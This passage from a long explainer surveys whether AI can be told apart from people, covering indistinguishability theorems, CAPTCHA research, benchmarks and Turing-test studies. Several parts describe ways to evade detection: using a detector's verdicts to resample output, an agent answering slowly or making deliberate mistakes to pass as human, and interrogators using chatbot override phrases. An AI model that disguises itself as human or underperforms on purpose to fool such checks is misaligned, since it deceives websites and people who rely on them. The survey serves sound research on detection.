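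Aaronson also considers the opposite possibility, that every program able to pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the test's length, so that none does much better than the table. He knows of no compelling evidence for this and doubts that anyone could prove it, since mathematicians in 2011 could not prove much simpler statements about computation. If the brain works like an efficient computer, then a compact program that imitates a person exists. But Gil Kalai pointed out to him that finding that program might still take exponential resources.

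### What training on the next token guarantees

Cao and Vempala proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (December 2025) that ordinary training can find a compact imitator of a body of text, if the tests are small enough and the training works perfectly. Their models are recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry stored values forward as memory. Training lowers the model's next-token loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that come next.

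In their setting, a distinguisher sees a genuine document up to some point and then $k$ more tokens, which are either the real continuation or one that the model generated. It answers 1 for "model" or 0 for "genuine". Its advantage is now an average over every starting point in the document:

$$a(d,p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[d_i(x)\mid x_{<i}=y_{<i}\big]-d_i(y)\Big)\right].$$

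Here $p$ is the source of the training documents, $q$ is the model, $n$ is the length of a document, $y$ is a real document, and $d_i$ is the distinguisher's answer at position $i$.

For the theorem, someone first chooses a window $k$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and limits on the distinguisher's size and running time. The distinguisher must itself be a recurrent network, with at most $\ell$ nodes. With a probability of at least 90%, a procedure that does nothing except minimise next-token loss then produces a model against which no distinguisher within those limits has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. For a fixed vocabulary, the number of nodes in the model is at most a constant times

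$$\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^4}\,(\ell+k).$$

With a window of 10 tokens, a tolerance of 0.1 and distinguishers of up to 1,000 nodes, the expression is about a billion. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16. The expression doesn't depend on the document's length, whereas the size of a lookup table grows exponentially with length.

### How a detector improves the imitator

The proof depends on what Cao and Vempala call boosting. Suppose a distinguisher $d$ has an advantage of $\alpha$ against a model $q$. They divide the model's output into blocks of $k$ tokens, and make each block that the distinguisher would flag less likely by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$:

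$$q'(\text{block}\mid\text{prefix})\;\propto\; q(\text{block}\mid\text{prefix})\,e^{-\alpha d}.$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that they then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (Blocks that start at neighbouring tokens overlap, so nobody can reweight all of them at once. The proof sorts the blocks by starting position into $k$ sets without overlaps and uses the set on which the distinguisher does best.) The boosting lemma guarantees that the new model is closer to the training text in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

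$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q')\;\le\; D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)-\frac{\alpha^2 n}{4k}.$$

The reason is easiest to see for a single block. Suppose the distinguisher flags a share $Q$ of the model's blocks and a smaller share $P$ of the genuine ones, with $Q-P=\alpha$. Reweighting lowers the log-probability of every flagged block by $\alpha$, so the average over genuine blocks falls by $\alpha P$. Rescaling then raises the log-probability of every block by at least $(\alpha-\alpha^2/2)\,Q$. The net gain in the average is at least $\alpha(Q-P)-\alpha^2Q/2$, which is at least $\alpha^2/2$. The lemma requires only half of this gain from each of the $n/k$ blocks.

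In the "happy to help" example, with each message as one block, a distinguisher that flags the phrase has an advantage of 0.1. Multiplying the probability of flagged blocks by $e^{-0.1}$ (about 0.905) and rescaling lowers the share of the model's messages that contain the phrase from 60% to 57.6%. The divergence per block falls by 0.0088, from 0.0204 to 0.0116, while the lemma guarantees a drop of at least 0.0025. Further rounds move the share towards 50%, where the distinguisher has no advantage.

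A working detector can therefore be used to make a better imitator. An operator who can run the detector doesn't need to retrain the model. She can have the model write a block and run the detector on it. If the detector flags the block, she discards it about 9.5% of the time and has the model write a replacement. The blocks she keeps have exactly the probabilities in the formula. Cao and Vempala mention a well-known training method that also works this way, the generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to recognise another's output and the second learns from the first's classifications.

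The theorem doesn't require anyone to have the detector, so it still applies if a website keeps its detector secret, even though secrecy would stop operators from using it like this. If a small distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the best model of a certain size, then a slightly larger model with that distinguisher built in has a loss per token that is lower by more than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$. A developer who trains the best model of the larger size will get a loss at least that low, whether or not that model contains anything like the distinguisher. If the loss falls by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$, then no small distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the smaller model.

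A model that guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\log V$, so at most $4k\log V/\varepsilon^2$ increases in size can each lower the loss by more than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a list of sizes ten times that long. At least 90% of the time, the next size up brings no drop that large, and the developer can stop after training two models.

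### Why computation matters

The size bound is modest, but the bound on running time is enormous. A network that writes one token at a time can't go back and discard a block it dislikes. To get the next token's probability right, the boosted model has to consider every way the block could continue. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 10, there are about $10^{47}$ continuations, and each further round of boosting multiplies the running time again. Even for a small vocabulary, the time in the theorem is

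$$\tau\cdot(k\,2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)},$$

where $\tau$ is the time allowed to the distinguisher. This grows at least exponentially in $k$. Block's table answers quickly but doesn't fit in the universe, while the model in the theorem may fit on a computer but might not finish a sentence.

Cao and Vempala think some of this computation is unavoidable, and they explain why with texts such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A person can easily write many such sentences by choosing two primes and multiplying them to get the number that comes first. A model that writes from left to right has to produce that number first and then factor it to finish the sentence correctly. Nobody knows how to factor large enough numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer. A distinguisher only has to multiply the two factors and check that they are prime. Assuming factoring is as hard as cryptographers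 believe, Cao and Vempala show that for long enough numbers, any efficient left-to-right model has a TV of at least 0.99 from the genuine texts.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model with exponential time can factor by brute force. It does show that an easy test may still distinguish human text from the output of a model that achieves low loss within a realistic time limit. The test works on texts whose author knew the ending before writing the beginning. But it would not expose an AI in conversation, because a person can't factor a large product sent by an interrogator either.

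### How far the theorem reaches

Factoring shows that imitating text and imitating a person are different tasks, and the theorem concerns only text. Its "human" source is the distribution of training documents, which mixes text by many authors. A model could match that distribution and still fail to pass for a particular living person, who shares memories of recent events with friends.

The theorem also doesn't cover an interrogator's freedom to choose questions. The distinguisher's advantage is an average over the beginnings of genuine documents. A question that exposes the model every time but appears in only one document in a million adds almost nothing to that average, but an interrogator who knows the question can ask it. Every comparison also starts from text that came from the training source, while an account that an AI has run since its first post contains mostly the AI's own earlier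 writing.

The tolerance limits a judge's average advantage from a window of $k$ tokens, but on a website with long records, small advantages can add up over many messages. To protect an account with a long history, the window would have to cover the whole record, and the bound on the model's size would then grow with the cube of the record's length.

The two sides also choose their resources in the reverse of the usual order in cryptography. A cryptographer first fixes an encryption scheme, which must then resist every efficient adversary, even one with far more computing power than the sender. Cao and Vempala first set a maximum size for the distinguisher, then train a model that is larger still. The guarantee does not cover larger distinguishers built later. The developer can respond with a larger model, but the theorem does not provide a single model that defeats all feasible tests.

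The theorem's setting differs from commercial practice in several ways. It concerns recurrent networks, while most current chatbots use transformers, a different design. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a model of a given size, but developers use gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments and doesn't guarantee that result. Cao and Vempala also leave open how many documents the training would need. Chatbots also receive further training, which can make their writing less like the source that the theorem compares it with.

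The boosting lemma is still just as useful to someone trying to evade detection, because it holds for any text model and any distinguisher with a known advantage, including a transformer and a commercial detector. It guarantees progress against that detector, measured by divergence, but doesn't guarantee that the model will evade a different one.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue in *Pseudointelligence* that a claim about a model's abilities means little unless someone states who evaluated the model and with what resources. They compare this to a coin toss, which is random enough for a player watching with the naked eye, but not for one who can use sensors and a fast computer to work out how the coin will land.

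In Murty and colleagues' definition, a model and an evaluator each learn from separate samples of some ability, such as answering a type of question correctly. The evaluator then questions either the model or the true source of correct answers for several rounds, and can adapt each question to earlier replies. The model passes if, with high probability, the evaluator's chances of accepting the model and the true source differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Murty and colleagues recommend giving evaluators more examples and computing power when developers spend more on a model. They also warn against deriving the evaluator directly from the model it judges, because the two may make the same mistakes. They do not prove bounds on how many examples or how much computing power an evaluator needs.

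In May 2026, Mitropolsky and colleagues turned the same concern into a game between AI models, the Generalized Turing Test. Model A passes against model B if B can't tell an A that is imitating B from another copy of B. The result depends on what information B happens to have as well as on A's ability. If every copy of B has a password in its configuration and begins by asking for it, A fails however capable it is. People use the same method when they ask a caller something that only the real friend would know. But if the rules let A talk to a copy of B before the test, A can ask for the password and then pass perfectly.

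If A is statistically close to B and B is statistically close to C, then A is close to C, because the distances at most add up. The same inference can fail in the Generalized Turing Test because the judge changes: B judges A's imitation and C judges B's. A may fool B, and B may fool C, while C catches A. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the inference holds in the test under extra conditions, but they don't claim that current models meet them. When they tested nine models available in April 2026 over 2,160 games, the inference held in just under 60% of cases under their strictest standard.

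The results of these games can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged freely, it recognised copies of itself in 39 of 40 games and caught Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it in 22 of 40, an advantage of about 0.53. After the researchers told Claude to ignore style and statements about identity, it caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 games, and its advantage fell to 0.04. When they also told Claude to ask harder questions, it caught Gemini in 5 of 25. The imitator's instructions stayed the same, so anyone who saw only the second set of games would have badly underestimated how different the two models are.

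GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem as a judge. It answered "different model" almost every time, so it caught Gemini in 36 of 38 games but recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39. Its advantage was about 0.13. More conversation helped strong judges. In a smaller experiment, Opus's success against Gemini rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, hardly improved as a judge of Gemini with more turns. All the players were AI models and most pairings had only 25 games, so the percentages don't apply to people. But the results show that a test can fail because the judge is weak, the instructions are bad or there is too little time.

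Nobody has proved that any deployed model is computationally indistinguishable from people. Cryptographers prove that two sources are indistinguishable by showing that any successful way of telling them apart would also solve a mathematical problem that nobody has managed to solve. For Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, the problem is to recognise the remainders of squares without knowing the secret primes. The method needs exact definitions of both sources. These exist for encrypted bits and for a known model's output with and without an undetectable watermark, but not for what people write. The evidence that a chatbot passes for a person therefore comes from tests in which particular judges failed to identify it with the questions and time they had.

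## Is there a task that people can do and machines cannot?

No task that a website judges by behaviour alone can keep out an AI that behaves almost exactly as people do. This follows from the definition of advantage. But nobody has shown that any current AI behaves that much like people on every task, and since the early 2000s websites have relied on tasks that machines of the time failed. Such tasks have become harder to find, and most of those left in late 2026 involved looking at pictures.

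### The simulation argument

A test sets a task and marks the response as a pass or a fail. It might ask for a joke, a sum, or a click on every picture that contains a bicycle. The mark depends only on the transcript, so the test is a distinguisher that answers "human" for a pass and "AI" for a fail. Its advantage is the gap between the two pass rates, so

$$\Pr[\text{AI passes}] \ge \Pr[\text{person passes}] - \text{Adv}.$$

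If people pass 95% of the time and the advantage is at most 5 points, the AI passes at least 90% of the time. Stricter marking doesn't help if the total variation distance between the AI's behaviour and people's is at most 0.05, since the AI would still pass a version that only 60% of people pass at least 55% of the time. If the AI is only computationally indistinguishable from people, the same reasoning covers every test a website could feasibly run, because the marking program is itself an efficient distinguisher.

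The argument requires the AI to be close to people on the questions in the test, but the AI doesn't have to understand the task or do it the way a person does. An AI that matches people in conversation may still fail to drag a picture of a sofa round a corner. If 95% of people and 5% of AIs pass a task, TV is at least 0.9 for that task, so the argument can't rule out such a task unless someone has shown that the AI is close to people on it.

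To pass as a person, an AI also has to be hard to tell from one over the whole session. Suppose people solve 95% of a type of puzzle, an AI solves 90%, and the results are independent. One puzzle would barely help tell them apart, but a website that set about 290 could do so while misclassifying only 5% of people and 5% of AIs. At half a minute per puzzle, that would take almost two and a half hours.

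A big enough lookup table would pass even a good task, so such a task is impossible only for machines with certain limits on memory, time or design.

A website can escape the argument only by relying on something other than behaviour. It can ask for a secret, such as a PIN that a bank posted to its customer. An AI without the PIN fails however human it seems, but the customer can give the PIN to an AI. The website can also require physical presence, such as at a counter where a clerk sees who turns up. Or it can attach a cost to each pass, so that a thousand accounts cost a thousand times as much as one. This limits how many accounts one operator can afford, though it doesn't reveal which users are AIs.

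### The CAPTCHA as a security assumption

The standard theory of CAPTCHAs comes from *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003). They took their method from cryptography, but replaced the unsolved mathematical problem behind an encryption scheme with an unsolved AI problem.

In their definition, an AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability for each instance, and the correct answers, which a large enough share of people must be able to give. The problem is hard if no existing program reaches a stated success rate within a stated time, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. A test is a CAPTCHA with parameters $(\alpha,\beta,\eta)$ if at least a share $\alpha$ of people pass with a probability above $\beta$, and if anyone with a program that passes with a probability above $\eta$ can use it to solve the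 hard AI problem.

Von Ahn and colleagues argued from the second condition that either no program passes the test, and websites can use it to tell people from computers, or some program passes, and AI researchers have a solution to a problem they cared about. For instance, a program that passes a test using distorted words should also be good at reading damaged print.

The claim holds only for programs. A website's protection also fails if someone pays people to solve the puzzles, and that solves no AI problem. When a program solves them, AI research benefits, but the website is left without a test.

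Von Ahn and colleagues accepted a version of the simulation argument, noting that nobody can prove that programs are unable to pass a test that people pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. This makes a CAPTCHA's assumption weaker than the one behind encryption. An efficient way to factor large numbers may not exist, but everyone who solves a CAPTCHA in ten seconds demonstrates that a physical system of modest size can do it. The assumption can only be that nobody has yet built a machine that can do the same, and it will stop being true at some unknown date.

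They also pointed out that repeating a test widens any gap between people and programs, but it also widens differences among people. Because of the parameter $\alpha$, a test can satisfy the definition even if some people can't pass it at all.

### Human-only puzzles and proof of human work

*Mitigating Dictionary Attacks on Password-Protected Local Storage* (Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, 2006) uses the same assumption to protect an encrypted disk rather than a website. A thief who copies such a disk can have a computer try one likely password after another. In the paper's design, the disk also stores many puzzles that only people can solve, without their answers. The password determines which puzzles the user has to solve, and the decryption key depends on both the password and the answers, so the thief needs human help for every guess. If the puzzles for one guess take ten seconds, a list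 of a million passwords takes about 116 days of continuous human work.

A website normally has the answer to the CAPTCHA it sets, but here the disk must not contain the answers, because the thief has the disk. *Designing Proof of Human-Work Puzzles for Cryptocurrency and Beyond* (Blocki and Zhou, 2016) proposes HumanCoin, a currency that needs puzzles with an even stronger property. In a currency such as Bitcoin, computers earn coins by doing calculations that take a lot of computing power and that any other computer can check. In HumanCoin, people earn coins by solving puzzles. Even the computer that creates a puzzle must be unable to solve it without a person, yet any computer must be able to check the solution without one. The paper shows how to build such puzzles from ordinary CAPTCHAs and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that, roughly, others can run it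 without finding the secrets inside.

Both designs fail if an AI can solve the puzzles as easily as people can. Computers would then mine HumanCoin as they mine other currencies. The disk's owner would be worse off than a website whose CAPTCHA stops working. The website can quickly switch to a new puzzle, but a thief who copied the disk years ago still has the old puzzles and can wait for a better AI.

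### How the gap has closed

Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted text. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how, once programs could read the text, designers switched to asking users to recognise objects in photographs, and once programs could do that, to small logic puzzles. In tests of AI agents on these older types, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, solved every Select Animal puzzle. The leading models solved 80–90% of Bingo puzzles, in which the user swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line.

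Some large providers have stopped relying on puzzles. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ACAPTCHA* that Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile instead score how a visitor behaves. The either-or claim doesn't apply to these systems, because fooling a behaviour score doesn't solve any AI problem that researchers had agreed was hard.

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle for which they thought people's intuition would work better than an agent's step-by-step planning. In one, the user counts circles that are visible only because they move against a noisy background. In another, the user works out which face of a die ends up on top after it rolls along a path. People with a background in computing solved 98.8%, in about 31 seconds on average, while the best AI, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%.

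That gap is very large, but Liu and colleagues selected for it. They kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, add that several of the types depend on animation or timed clicks, which an agent that sees only screenshots cannot follow. Such failures may be due more to how the agent receives the page than to what its model can work out.

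Liu and colleagues also argue that cost protects the website even when an AI sometimes succeeds, but this argument depends on the most expensive model, GPT-5.2. It cost about $3,122 to run on 135 puzzles and solved about 8, or roughly $390 per success. Gemini 3 Flash attempted 519 puzzles for $6.50 in total and solved about 17, or roughly 40 cents per success. By Liu and colleagues' own standard, machine success rates have to be close to zero.

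Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, tested whether AI models could read ASCII art, in which letters and digits are drawn with keyboard characters. None of the models correctly read any of the 500 strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, whether they received them as text or as images. Chong states that most people can read such strings but gives no measured pass rate for people, so the size of the gap is unknown. He calls the puzzles exceptionally effective today but leaves open whether they will remain so.

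Ding and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. Their 125 puzzles require the user to work out a three-dimensional scene and then act on it with clicks and drags, for example by moving vehicles out of the way so that a red car can leave. The puzzles don't require speed or the ability to see motion that a screenshot would miss. People solved 94.1% in an average of 33 seconds, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. At its highest reasoning setting, on one version of each puzzle, it solved 83.2%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% at its lowest setting and 74.4% at its highest. The same model's pass rate on a website would therefore vary with how much the model's operator is willing to spend.

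The scores from the two sets of puzzles don't show a trend, because both the puzzles and the models differ. But Ding and colleagues also found a more general reason to doubt that gaps between people and machines last. A website needs a fresh puzzle for every visitor and has to mark the answers automatically, so it needs a program that produces puzzles together with their solutions. That program can also produce unlimited training examples. After Ding and colleagues trained a small model on examples from their own generator, its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, above that of Kimi K3, an open model more than 250 times its size. Chong also lists it as a persistent problem that AI can learn a task if people can label it at scale.

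The small model also improved on seven other benchmarks. Its score rose by 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms, and by 17.2 and 10 points on two collections of older CAPTCHAs. This is close to what von Ahn and colleagues had predicted, since work on a CAPTCHA produced an ability useful elsewhere. It also suggests that a model that learns one kind of puzzle may get better at others it has never seen, so several kinds could stop working as tests together.

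### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly a gap can close on a fixed type of task. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a way to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people.

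On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it carried forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, though Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that it did so only on the adapted setup.

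The adapted result is the relevant one for a website, because a website cannot control how a visitor's AI runs. A benchmark's organisers fix the setup so that they can compare models fairly. Part of the early gap came from the setup as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the company's GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in July once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on. Anyone who judged AI's ability by the official score would have overestimated how well such games separate people from machines.

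The figure for people also means only that each game can be solved by people, whereas a CAPTCHA needs nearly every person to be able to solve whichever game they get, and to do so quickly.

### What machines still get wrong

The errors that machines still make are mostly visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Across 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

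But the best models rarely made errors of any kind. The top five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The top five's average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and four close variants of a question.

A website could try to use that inconsistency by asking several variants several times, but it would first need to know how consistent people are. Four variants asked four times each make 16 questions. A person who answers easy questions correctly 99% of the time would get all 16 right only 85% of the time, and a bored or hurried visitor would do worse.

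Other benchmarks contain harder visual tasks. Before adding GPT-6 Astra to its comparison, *HumanSightBench* (2026) had 2,876 questions about images, and eight models all failed 461 of them in each of three runs. These 461 questions tested several skills, including reading text in images and tracking moving objects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failed answers to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Where five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Shared weaknesses are useful to a CAPTCHA designer because a bot's operator gains little by switching to another model.

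People are not better than machines at vision in general. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about the positions of objects in real scenes. On questions such as which object is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that involved a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another one, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, a designer who chose one of these questions on the assumption that machines are bad at spatial vision would have built a test that favours machines.

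### Could everyone pass?

A large gap between the average scores of people and machines isn't enough for a public website, because the people who fail are real visitors. Liu and colleagues gave their puzzles to a second group, eight people with no computing background, who solved 85.2%, compared with 98.8% for the first group. If a million visitors did as well as the second group, 148,000 would fail at the first attempt. The group's oldest member, who was between 80 and 90, solved 66.7%. Ding and colleagues used three of their own authors for their comparison with AI, so their figure of 94.1% is weak evidence of how older or disabled people would do.

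Repeating the test makes this problem worse. Suppose a website sets 31 puzzles like those of Ding and colleagues and admits anyone who solves at least 27. If the results are independent, a visitor who solves 94.1% of such puzzles gets in about 97% of the time, and an AI that solves 74.1% gets in about 7% of the time. But a person who solves two out of three gets in less than 1% of the time. The website would turn that person away more often than the AI, and everyone else would have to spend 17 minutes on the puzzles.

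Some people can't pass certain tests at all. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle, and a screen reader turns ASCII art into a string of slashes and underscores. The World Wide Web Consortium therefore tells websites, in its widely used Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, to offer CAPTCHAs in forms that suit different senses. Sound is the obvious alternative to pictures. Chong tested models on questions about recordings with background noise or overlapping voices. They coped surprisingly well with overlapping speech, though noise still lowered their scores. He considers the remaining gap between people and models too small for a robust test, and warns that people listening to a foreign language may do badly.

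A website that offers a choice of puzzles is only as secure as the puzzle AI solves most often. Suppose an AI solves 10% of the picture puzzles and 60% of the audio puzzles. The website can't tell from behaviour who needs audio, so it has to let any visitor choose it, and the AI can get through 60% of the time. The website could ask for proof of a disability instead, but then it would be relying on a document rather than behaviour, and disabled visitors would have to disclose something that nobody else has to.

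Plain text reaches more people than any other form. Blind people can hear it, deaf people can read it, and deafblind people can use a braille display. But the best models also make the fewest mistakes on text. They still make some visual errors, and a test based on those could slow down some AI traffic for a while if the human visitors see well and are used to computers. Those errors can't support a test that all people pass and machines fail, and nothing in the results for text or sound suggests that either form could.

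### A test that only machines pass

It is much easier to design a task that machines can do and people cannot. Services meant for AI agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote, might want such a test to keep people out. Several open-source projects set tasks like computing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text. Xu and colleagues object that a ten-line script can do this, so passing shows that the user is automated but not that it is an AI agent. Their own test, aCAPTCHA, is meant to exclude both people and simple scripts.

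An aCAPTCHA session has three rounds. In each one, the visitor receives a dense technical story and a question about it, and has to send a short answer to the server within 15 seconds. Later stories refer to earlier ones, so the visitor has to remember them. The facts needed for an answer are scattered through the text, which is supposed to defeat scripts that only search for keywords.

The time limit, written $\tau$, is what excludes people. It has to be well above the time an agent needs and well below the time a person needs:

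$$T_{\text{AI}} \ll \tau \ll T_{\text{human}}.$$

Xu and colleagues estimate the human time from published figures on reading, reacting and typing. People read silently at about 5 tokens a second, so a story of average length, 682 tokens, takes 136 seconds. A minimal reaction takes 0.35 seconds, and typing a 10-token answer takes about 11 seconds. The total is 148 seconds, which is nearly ten times the limit and includes no time to think.

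They call this a strict lower bound, but they didn't test it on people. The estimate assumes that a visitor reads every word, whereas someone who looks at the question first might skim for the answer and sometimes guess correctly. Even so, to pass, a person would have to be about ten times as fast as the estimate in three consecutive rounds. The formal security proof adds little, because it assumes that anyone who lacks the required abilities will almost always fail within the limit, which is nearly the same as its conclusion.

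Xu and colleagues ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, using the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its median time per round was 7.1 seconds, and it stayed within the time limit in 18 sessions (90%). That percentage measures only speed. Some sessions ended early because of wrong answers, so there were 47 rounds in total instead of 60 (three per session). At least seven sessions therefore stopped before the third round, which means the agent passed at most 13 sessions (65%).

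A test that agents pass only 65% of the time is still informative if people almost never pass it. Suppose half of all visitors are agents that try their best and pass 65% of the time, and the other half are people, who never pass. Any visitor who passes is then a machine or has one answering for them. A visitor who fails has a 74% chance of being a person, because all of the people fail and 35% of the agents do.

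The second figure holds only if agents try to pass. An agent trying to look human can wait three minutes before it answers. It then fails every time, as people do, so the test's advantage against it is zero. If every agent does this, a visitor who fails has a 50% chance of being a person, the same as before the test. A machine can always answer at human speed, even though people can't match a machine's. It can also hide fast arithmetic, as Turing expected, by pausing and making mistakes.

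Xu and colleagues expect the gap that aCAPTCHA relies on to widen, because models are getting faster and human reading speed is not. By contrast, the gap that an ordinary CAPTCHA relies on shrinks as AI improves. Faster models still don't help a website that wants to keep AI out, because a model doesn't have to answer as fast as it can.

Passing the test shows only that a machine was working during the test. Xu and colleagues argue that a person using a chatbot will be too slow to pass if they take part in any step, and that if they take part in none, the chatbot is acting as an agent anyway. Their argument doesn't cover what happens after the test. A person can get onto a network for agents by having an agent take the test, and can then write every post by hand.

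## How well do human judges and software tell AI from people in conversation and text?

People do no better than chance at picking out an AI in a short typed conversation if someone has told it what kind of person to play. Software does much better, and the best detectors of 2026 catch about 97% of texts that a model wrote from start to finish. In most tests, they wrongly flag fewer than one human text in a thousand. They miss far more AI text when a model has rewritten a person's draft, or when someone has reworked a model's text to avoid detection.

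### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had an interrogator exchange messages with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes and then say which was the person. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. The software delayed the AI's replies according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers wouldn't reveal which was the AI. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

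In the best-known result, interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human in 73% of games. It was prompted to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the same persona, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was picked in 56% of games. Without the persona, the models still received the game's instructions, some recent news and the information that they were in a Turing test, but interrogators picked GPT-4.5 in only 36% of games and Llama in 38%.

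A score near 50% could also mean that the interrogators weren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen checked for this with ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and with GPT-4o without a persona. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%, so they could recognise some machines. Some who picked ELIZA thought it was too rude to be an AI.

GPT-4.5 is still distinguishable from people despite its score of 73%. The interrogators were right only 27% of the time, so reversing their answers gives an advantage of 0.46. Reversing them works only if the judge knows that the AI has this persona, because it gives the wrong answer in most games against models without one. Jones and Bergen point out that two real people would also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like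 introverted nineteen-year-olds too.

The result also depends on who is judging. Llama with the persona fooled Prolific participants in 65% of games but undergraduates in 45%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge they shared with the human player, such as campus slang and places to have lunch. Even so, GPT-4.5 fooled the students in 69% of games.

### Longer games and newer models

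Jones and Bergen ran a version with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In the short games, Prolific participants had picked Llama 65% of the time. The extra time may have helped the interrogators, though the difference could be chance, and they were still right less than half the time against GPT-5 and Llama.

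Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail in Finnish, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models are trained on and its everyday form is very different from its formal one. They gave the model the description of the experiment that human players received and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. The 36 judges had no time limit and asked about five questions each. Of these judges, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

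With so few games, the judges' true advantage could be as high as about 0.36, so the result is weaker evidence than a pass in a thousand games would be. The platform also removed length and speed as clues by giving the model the length of each human answer and showing both answers at once. Still, ChatGPT 5.2 passed with these judges without being told how to seem human, whereas GPT-4.5 had failed when Jones and Bergen gave it only the goal and the background.

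Tests with a single partner are closer to a website's situation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises an early one in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people only 67%, so their advantage against GPT-4 was 0.13 (0.67 − 0.54). *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. The players were right in 68% of games, close to the 70% in Turing's forecast.

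### What judges look for

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and asked about feelings, opinions or humour in 50%. They asked about knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had imagined, in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried standard ways of overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because the models' training data contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind.

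The Finnish judges based a third of their assessments on language, mainly on whether an answer sounded colloquial. One judge cited a missing comma and an informal word form as signs of a person. Assessments based on language were wrong much more often than right, with a net score of −0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always right. Judges did better when they looked for memories and tastes (0.14) or probed for known weaknesses of language models (0.29), but half of all the judges began with language.

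Whether experience with AI helps is unclear. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between players' accuracy and their knowledge of language models or use of chatbots. However, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognising AI answers, though no better at recognising human ones.

### Imitating a particular person

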